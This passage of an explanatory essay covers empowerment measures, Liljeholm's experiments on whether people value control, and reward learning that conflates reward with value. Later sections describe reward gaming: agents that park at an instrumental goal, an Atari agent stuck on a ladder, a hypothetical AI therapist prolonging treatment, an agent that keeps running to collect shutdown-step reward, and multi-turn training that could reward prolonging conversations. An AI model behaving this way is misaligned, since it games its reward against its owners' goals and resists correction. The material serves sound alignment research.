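Even then, more bits can mean a lower return. Suppose that in room 3 the left lever gives the first outcome half the time and the right lever never does, while in room 4 the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Room 3 has more empowerment (0.32 bits against 0.28) and more divergence (0.31 against 0.28). But if each outcome is equally likely to be the valuable one, choosing the better lever returns (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 on average in room 3 and 0.8 in room 4. With two outcomes, this average depends only on the difference between the levers' probabilities, which is 0.5 in room 3 and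 0.6 in room 4. Both information measures also give extra weight to ruling an outcome out completely, as the right lever does in room 3.

Tarsney showed that if one room offers every lottery another does, it is at least as good for every goal. It also has at least as much empowerment. But a room with at least as many bits of empowerment as another doesn't necessarily offer every lottery the other does, as rooms 3 and 4 show.

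### Do people value control for its own sake?

Liljeholm bases her argument for instrumental divergence on the fact that people's wants change. Someone who is equally hungry and thirsty might not care whether they get food or water now, but after a large meal they will want water. An environment in which one action brings food and another brings water lets them switch. She therefore defines divergence over the outcomes themselves, regardless of their current worth. She also suggests that control may have intrinsic value, so that people seek it even when it brings no extra reward.

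Liljeholm and a colleague tested this in 2016 with 24 undergraduates, who played slot machines for imaginary money. Each machine paid out blue, green or red tokens. In each of 36 rounds, a student chose between two rooms with two machines each, then had to play six times there. In a zero-divergence room, both machines produced the colours with the same probabilities. In a high-divergence room, one machine had probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for the three colours and the other had 0, 0.3 and 0.7, which gives a divergence of 0.7 bits. Every few rounds the tokens' values changed, always after the student had chosen a room.

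When both rooms had the same expected payoff, students chose the high-divergence room significantly more often than chance. Their average preference was about one standard deviation from indifference, which is a large effect. When the zero-divergence room had the higher expected payoff, $2.30 against $1.95, their choices did not differ significantly from chance. The researchers took this as a sign that students were giving up money for control. But the $1.95 is an average over one machine worth $2.30 and another worth $1.60, so a student who kept to the better machine lost nothing by choosing the high-divergence room.

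Students might also have liked the variety of colours. In a second experiment, with 24 new participants, a computer alternated between the machines in some rooms, which kept the variety but removed the participants' control. Participants chose the high-divergence room more often when they could play it themselves than when the computer would play it, in which case their choices were close to chance.

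In *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments*, Norton and Liljeholm (2020) repeated the task with a brain scanner and real money, and analysed data from 26 participants. They modelled the value of a room as its expected payoff plus a bonus proportional to its divergence. This model predicted choices better than expected payoff alone, and activity in two regions of the prefrontal cortex followed it.

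A bonus treats control as valuable in itself, but control could also be a means to reward, since someone who expects the token values to change can work out that a high-divergence room will pay more. Liljeholm (2022), in *Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization*, compared the two explanations with 120 online participants. Her forward-planning model allows each colour to be worth anything from −$3 to $3, picks the better machine for each combination of values, and averages the results. It fitted people's choices better than a model with a divergence bonus did, and it earned more money in simulations.

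The study included a test where the two explanations predict different choices. In some pairs of rooms, a small increase in divergence let players avoid one colour completely, which is useful if that colour might lose them money. In other pairs the increase was similar, but players could avoid the colour in both rooms. The extra divergence attracted players more when it made avoiding the colour possible, as the planning model predicts, but only when they could choose the machines themselves.

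The planning explanation seems better so far because it accounts for the preference with the same calculation that favours room 1 when goals are uncertain. However, participants avoided zero-divergence rooms even when the computer played, which neither model predicts. The overall preference was also small. People chose the higher-divergence room 58% of the time when they controlled both rooms and 54% when the computer did, perhaps partly because the highest divergence was only about 0.29 bits, compared with 0.7 in 2016.

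*Substance use and the value of control* (Giovanni and Liljeholm, 2026) reports a similar task with 133 people who had used alcohol, opioids, sedatives or stimulants. People who had abstained for at least three months preferred controllable rooms, while current users did not, and the difference was clearest for stimulants. Abstinence might restore the preference, or people who value control might find it easier to abstain. The study did not fit the forward-planning model to its data, so it leaves open whether the preference is for a means or an end. All of these experiments come from Liljeholm's laboratory, and a replication elsewhere would strengthen the evidence for the basic effect.

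### An agent that seeks empowerment

Salge and colleagues proposed that an agent seeking empowerment would behave in ways that help with a wide range of tasks. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) tested what such an agent does by using each state's empowerment as its reward. In a grid world, the agent went to the centre, where it could reach the most distinguishable futures. On a hill that was easier to descend than to climb, it climbed to the top.

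Ji and colleagues call the control an agent could have *potential* empowerment. *Effective* empowerment is the information the agent's behaviour actually carries about its future. An agent that seeks potential empowerment climbs the hill, while one that seeks effective empowerment follows different routes down it.

An agent at the centre of a grid can easily reach a reward in any corner, but it must leave the centre to collect it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for empowerment could stay in a small area with many reachable states. The parcel example has the same problem. Suppose the robot can also wait at the door with the key indefinitely. It can then wait, unlock the door or give up, which gives it 1.43 bits of one-step empowerment, compared with 0 bits once the episode ends. If empowerment is its only reward, the robot fetches the key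 and then waits forever. Its task return is 0, but it would have been 0.81 if the robot had unlocked the door.

Removing the option to wait doesn't fully solve this. If the lock opens only half the time, the robot still has 0.32 bits of empowerment after fetching the key, compared with 0 bits after forcing the door or recharging. It therefore fetches the key, for a return of at most 0.45, instead of recharging for a return of 0.7.

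The robot may also be wrong about how much control it has. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes between objective empowerment, which is calculated from the true transition probabilities, and subjective empowerment, which is calculated from the agent's beliefs. If somebody changed the lock without the robot knowing, a robot that can only unlock or give up has 0.76 bits of subjective empowerment at the door with the key, but zero objective empowerment.

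Empowerment is defined without goals, but Ji and colleagues need an assumption about goals to connect it to later rewards. They prove that in an MDP with finitely many states, a state's empowerment sets a lower limit on how well an agent starting there can adapt to an unknown reward. The proof assumes that the distribution of rewards is isotropic, meaning that it favours no direction in the space of possible rewards. Without that condition, an agent starting in an empowered state may be unable to adapt at all.

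The result also fails when states are continuous. A robot that can set a dial to any of 1,024 positions within a millimetre has 10 bits of control, but if the reward varies smoothly with the position, all the settings are worth almost the same. The number of bits also depends on how finely we can measure. A formula in *C-STEP* (2026), which uses empowerment to train mobile agents to move safely, implies that halving a small measurement noise along one dimension adds one bit to every state, which leaves the ranking of states unchanged.

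### Control over things that nobody wants

Suppose an assistant tries to maximise a *person's* empowerment. It can install either a panel that sets the wallpaper to any of 1,024 colours or a panel with two buttons, one that reliably brings the parcel and one that reliably brings a full battery. The first panel gives 10 bits of control and the second gives 1 bit, so the assistant installs the first, even if the person has no interest in wallpaper. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that this can happen with an arbitrarily large gap between the two scores.

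They also prove a result in the other direction, using Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain we can be about something that we usually guess correctly. Suppose a person has one of N equally likely goals, that no outcome satisfies two of them, and that the person succeeds with an average probability p of at least 1/N. Anyone who sees the outcome can guess the goal correctly with probability p, and information about the goal can reach the outcome only through the person's actions. It follows that

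empowerment ≥ log₂ N − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. With two goals and a success rate of 0.9, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, which is exactly the empowerment of room 1. So a person can't be good at attaining many different goals without having a certain amount of empowerment, but they can have a great deal of it and attain none of them.

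Measuring how much the outcome reveals about the person's goal would rule out the wallpaper panel, but this measure can stay the same when the person gets what they want much less often. Suppose somebody swaps the levers in room 1 without telling the person who pulls them. The person now gets what they want 10% of the time instead of 90%, but the mutual information between goal and outcome is still 0.53 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal from the outcome as well as before.

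In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that attainment, goal revelation and empowerment were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. They conclude that only attainment gives a positive guarantee, and calculating attainment requires a list of goals.

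## What happens when instrumental value is paid out as reward?

A robot rewarded for empowerment may fetch the key and then wait at the door forever, because empowerment doesn't depend on what the owner wants. State values do, but a robot can get stuck in the same way if a designer adds them to the reward.

In the parcel example, standing at the door with the key has a value of 0.9. Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 0.9 for every step that ends there, and the robot can wait indefinitely. Fetching the key and then waiting forever has a return of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, while fetching the key and unlocking the door at once has a return of 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.71. The robot therefore never gets the parcel. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it subtracts the value of the state the robot leaves, so the reward for each step of waiting is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 instead of 0.9.

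If the robot can't wait, the mistake does less damage, but the key's value still counts twice, once as a reward for holding the key and once through the parcel. If the lock opens only half the time, the robot gets 0.5 for holding the key and expects another 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from unlocking the door. The total of 0.95 is more than the 0.7 it would get from recharging, so it fetches the key, and its true return is 0.45.

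### Average reward and relative value

Marklund and colleagues study how bad this mistake can get. They consider processes that never end and have no discounting. The total reward is usually infinite in this setting, so they judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step. ρ* denotes the highest average that any policy achieves.

State values need a similar adjustment. The *relative value* of a state is the expected sum of the differences between the rewards and ρ*, if the agent starts there and acts optimally:

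V*(s) = lim E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ) − ρ*)] as γ → 1

The relative value V*(s) of a state s is how much more reward an agent collects by starting in s than it would at the average rate ρ*. Relative values satisfy a version of Bellman's equation, V*(s) = r(s) − ρ* + E[V*(s′)], where s′ is the next state under the optimal policy.

A *proxy reward* r̂ is a reward that an agent maximises in place of the true reward r. Marklund and colleagues say that it conflates reward and value if

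c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V*

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and at most 1. They call β the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the proxy is simply the value function. The definition allows for c and k because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy has the highest average.

### An example with three states

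Their example has a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. For instance, a robot might wait for an order (the common state), stand at the door with the key (the instrumental goal), and get the parcel (the terminal goal).

In the common state, the robot can stay or try to move to the instrumental goal, and each attempt succeeds with probability ε. At the instrumental goal, it can stay or move to the terminal goal, and this move always succeeds. From the terminal goal, it always returns to the common state.

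Marklund and colleagues use M = 20 and ε = 1/15 in their diagram. With these values, a robot that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state and one step in each of the other two. A full round averages 17 steps and earns −1 + 20 = 19, so the average reward per step is 19/17 ≈ 1.12, the optimum. If the robot stays at the instrumental goal, its average reward is −1, the lowest possible for any policy.

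Only differences in relative value matter, so we can set the value of the common state to 0. Its equation is then 0 = 0 − 1.12 + V*(instrumental)/15, which gives the instrumental goal a value of 16.76. The terminal goal has a value of 20 − 1.12 = 18.88. The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of any state, but its value is almost as high as the terminal goal's because the terminal goal is only one step away.

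| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Relative value | 0 | 16.76 | 18.88 |
| Proxy reward, β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.78 | 19.89 |
| Proxy reward, β = 0.2 | 0 | 2.55 | 19.78 |

The averages for the two policies are as follows.

| Policy | True average | Proxy average, β = 0.1 | Proxy average, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 0.78 | 2.55 |
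| Always move on | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.31 |

With β = 0.2, the proxy still gives almost eight times as much reward for the terminal goal as for the instrumental one. But a robot that maximises the proxy goes to the door and stays there, which is the worst it could do for its owner. With β = 0.1, the robot still gets the parcels.

### Why a small error can be enough

Marklund and colleagues prove that any degree of conflation can have this effect in some version of the example. For any minimum degree β₀, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1. Their proof uses ε below β₀/3 and M above 9/β₀².

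A policy's stationary distribution is the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. Staying in the common state gives shares of (1, 0, 0), staying at the instrumental goal gives (0, 1, 0), and always moving on gives (15/17, 1/17, 1/17). Every other policy gives a mixture of these three. A policy's average reward is the sum of the state rewards weighted by its shares, so no policy earns a higher average reward than the best of these three.

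The robot can spend all its time at the instrumental goal but at most 1/17 of it at the terminal goal. It can therefore collect a proxy reward at the instrumental goal on every step, while the reward of 20 at the terminal goal adds at most 20/17 ≈ 1.18 per step. If the proxy were wrong only about the instrumental goal, the reward there would have to exceed 1.25 to make the robot stay.

We can also draw the shares as points in a triangle with one corner for each state. The achievable points form a very flat triangle along the side between the common state and the instrumental goal. If we draw the reward as an arrow, the best policy's point is the one farthest in the arrow's direction. When M is large, the arrow points almost directly towards the terminal goal, at nearly a right angle to the long upper edge of the flat triangle. Tilting the arrow slightly towards the instrumental goal therefore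 moves the best point from the flat triangle's peak to its corner nearest the instrumental goal.

"Even slight conflation" here means that for any nonzero degree of conflation, however small, there is an environment where it does harm. In any one version of the example, a small enough degree does no harm. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the two policies tie at β ≈ 0.126. For large M and small ε, the tie comes at roughly 1/M + ε, so with M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, a degree of about 0.002 is enough to make the robot stay.

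### How value gets into a learned reward

Designers may put value into a reward on purpose, to speed up learning. It can also get in by accident when a program learns the reward from people's choices. In the usual method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person sees two short stretches of behaviour, or *partial trajectories*, and picks the better one. The program assumes that the person picks A over B with probability

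σ(sum of rewards along A − sum of rewards along B)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference into a probability. It then looks for the rewards that best fit the choices.

The standard model ignores where a path leads. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly, with a small cost for each step. If one path has a total cost of 1 and another has a total cost of 2, the standard model predicts that people will favour the first. But most people would favour whichever path gets the robot closer to the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy therefore propose that people judge a path by its *bootstrapped return*, the sum of the rewards along it plus the value they assign to its final state.

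Suppose the owner in the parcel example compares a clip in which the robot fetches the key with one in which it fails to force the door. Neither clip contains any reward, so the standard model predicts even odds. If the owner judges by bootstrapped return, the first clip scores 0.9 and the second 0, and the owner picks the first with probability σ(0.9) ≈ 0.71. A program that uses the standard model can fit this preference only by assigning a reward to fetching the key.

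Marklund and colleagues prove that in one case the reward the program learns equals the value function plus a constant. They assume that people choose by bootstrapped return, that the data are unlimited, and that rewards depend only on the state. They also assume that each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state, and that the comparisons link all the states, directly or through others.

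The proof is short. Both paths start in the same state s₀, so its reward cancels, and the person picks the step to s₁ over the step to s₁′ with probability

σ(V(s₁) − V(s₁′))

The program explains the same choice by σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′)). With unlimited data the two probabilities match, so the differences in r̂ equal the differences in V. (The proof counts the reward of the final state in the standard model's score, although the paper's formula for paths that end in s_T stops one state earlier. If we applied that formula literally, both paths would always get the same score and the program would learn nothing from them.)

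Their third theorem applies this to the three-state example. If people's values are the optimal ones and the other assumptions hold, a robot that maximises the learned reward stays at the instrumental goal for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

With ε = 1/15, any M above about 1.08 is enough. The people in this theorem make no mistakes about the world and choose according to what the instrumental goal is worth. The whole error comes from the program's model of their choices.

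With longer paths, the learned reward also reflects the rewards along the way, so it is no longer exactly the value function. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment here too, but their theorems about learning cover only single steps.

### Which environments are at risk

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make the error severe:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
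- Some states have a high value, and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

They acknowledge that their first theorem applies only to their example and leave a general version for future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real cases, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*.

Their evidence from trained agents comes mainly from Atari games. They report that Ibarz and colleagues trained agents in 2018 on rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ends the game. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, and a video shows a high learned reward as it moves up the ladder. (Van Roy (2025) credits this case to Christiano and colleagues instead, in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*.)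 In *Private Eye*, the agent walked back and forth beneath a window where a suspect was hiding.

The ladder fits the theory well because the agent can stay on the top rung indefinitely but can complete the level only once. *Private Eye* is less clear. The agent sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed, and Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward model may also have given reward for *almost* catching him, which is a different error. They don't report how closely the learned reward followed the value function in either game, so the cases illustrate the mechanism without measuring it.

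Their other examples are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the program learns its reward from transcripts of such sessions, it may learn a reward for the short periods themselves. A cured patient stops coming, so the program could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

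In another example, the owner's final goal is for the agent to shut down. If the proxy rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent may keep running to keep taking them. Marklund and colleagues describe this as self-preservation becoming an end in itself. But on the causal definition of instrumental value, staying on is still a means, because the agent does it to get the reward for those steps.

### Paying out the advantage instead

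An action's advantage also includes information about the future, but it is safe to use as a reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) assume that people judge a path by the sum of its advantages under the optimal policy, which measures how far the path falls short of optimal decisions. Under this assumption, the usual method learns the advantage function and treats it as a reward.

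Using the exact advantage function as the reward preserves the optimal policies, because it is the reward that potential-based shaping with Φ = V* produces. No advantage is above 0, so an agent can't earn more than 0 by going around a loop. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of −1 − 1.12 = −2.12, while moving on has an advantage of 0.

A learned advantage function contains errors, however, so a loop that should earn nothing may earn a little. Without a discount, an agent can then collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop and never finishing its task. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned advantage as reward with simply taking the action that has the highest learned advantage in each state. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences, the two approaches performed differently 75 times, and the researchers' hypothesis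 correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. The prediction depends on whether the best loop earns more or less than 0 and on whether the optimal policy ends the episode. Including steps after the end of an episode in the preference comparisons brought the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem.

An agent avoids this problem if it simply chooses the action with the highest advantage at each step, because it never adds up advantages over time. Choosing the action that leads to the highest-value state also works, since values cause the problem only when the agent adds them up as rewards. At the instrumental goal, for example, staying leads to a state worth 16.76 and moving on leads to one worth 18.88, so a robot that looks only one step ahead moves on.

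Knox and colleagues point out that developers of language models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 treated each reply as a separate decision when training on human preferences, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This training gives a model no incentive to prolong a conversation to collect more reward later. Training it to maximise the sum of such rewards over many turns could create that incentive.

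### Learning rewards and values separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose keeping the usual method but replacing its model of how people choose with one in which they choose by bootstrapped return. The modified method fits two functions, a reward r and a value V, and then trains the agent on r alone.

Choices between paths can determine the split between means and ends, as can preferences between histories, but optimal behaviour does not. Suppose the owner compares two clips of the robot standing at the door with the key, for one step in the first and three in the second. Both clips end in the same state, so that state's value cancels out of the comparison. If the owner has no preference between them, holding the key has no reward of its own. An owner who liked the robot to hold the key would choose the longer clip.

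Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general under two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories. The second is that the person prefers one partial path to another exactly when they prefer the futures they imagine following from it. These imagined futures don't have to be realistic, but the starting state must have no lasting effect on how often each state occurs in them. Under these axioms, if functions r and V together fit all of the person's preferences between partial paths, then r expresses the person's goals.

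They tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, so placed a high value on all the corners. The program recovered the same reward from both. With short paths that ended in different states, it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the values were large compared with the rewards, and faster when both paths in each pair ended in the same state.

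The method also recovers the right reward if people ignore the future altogether, since V can be 0 everywhere. It can fail if people choose by advantage and have false beliefs about the environment. In the treasure example, somebody who thinks the robot can pass through the left wall would see walking into that wall as a good decision, and the program would learn to reward it.

The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, but real people won't. Van Roy adds that a person may think in terms of different states from the program's. For instance, if an owner cares whether the robot has already kept a customer waiting, and the program's states leave this out, the owner's choices would seem inconsistent.

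Marklund and colleagues doubt that a program can separate means from ends perfectly. The effect of imperfect separation depends on the environment. Halving the degree of conflation from 0.2 to 0.1 gets the robot moving again when M = 20 and ε = 1/15, but makes no difference when M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000. Van Roy also recommends in the notes that agents keep learning about the reward while they act, and ask for guidance when a mistake could do serious harm. A robot that has stood at the door for a hundred steps could then check whether its owner wants it there.
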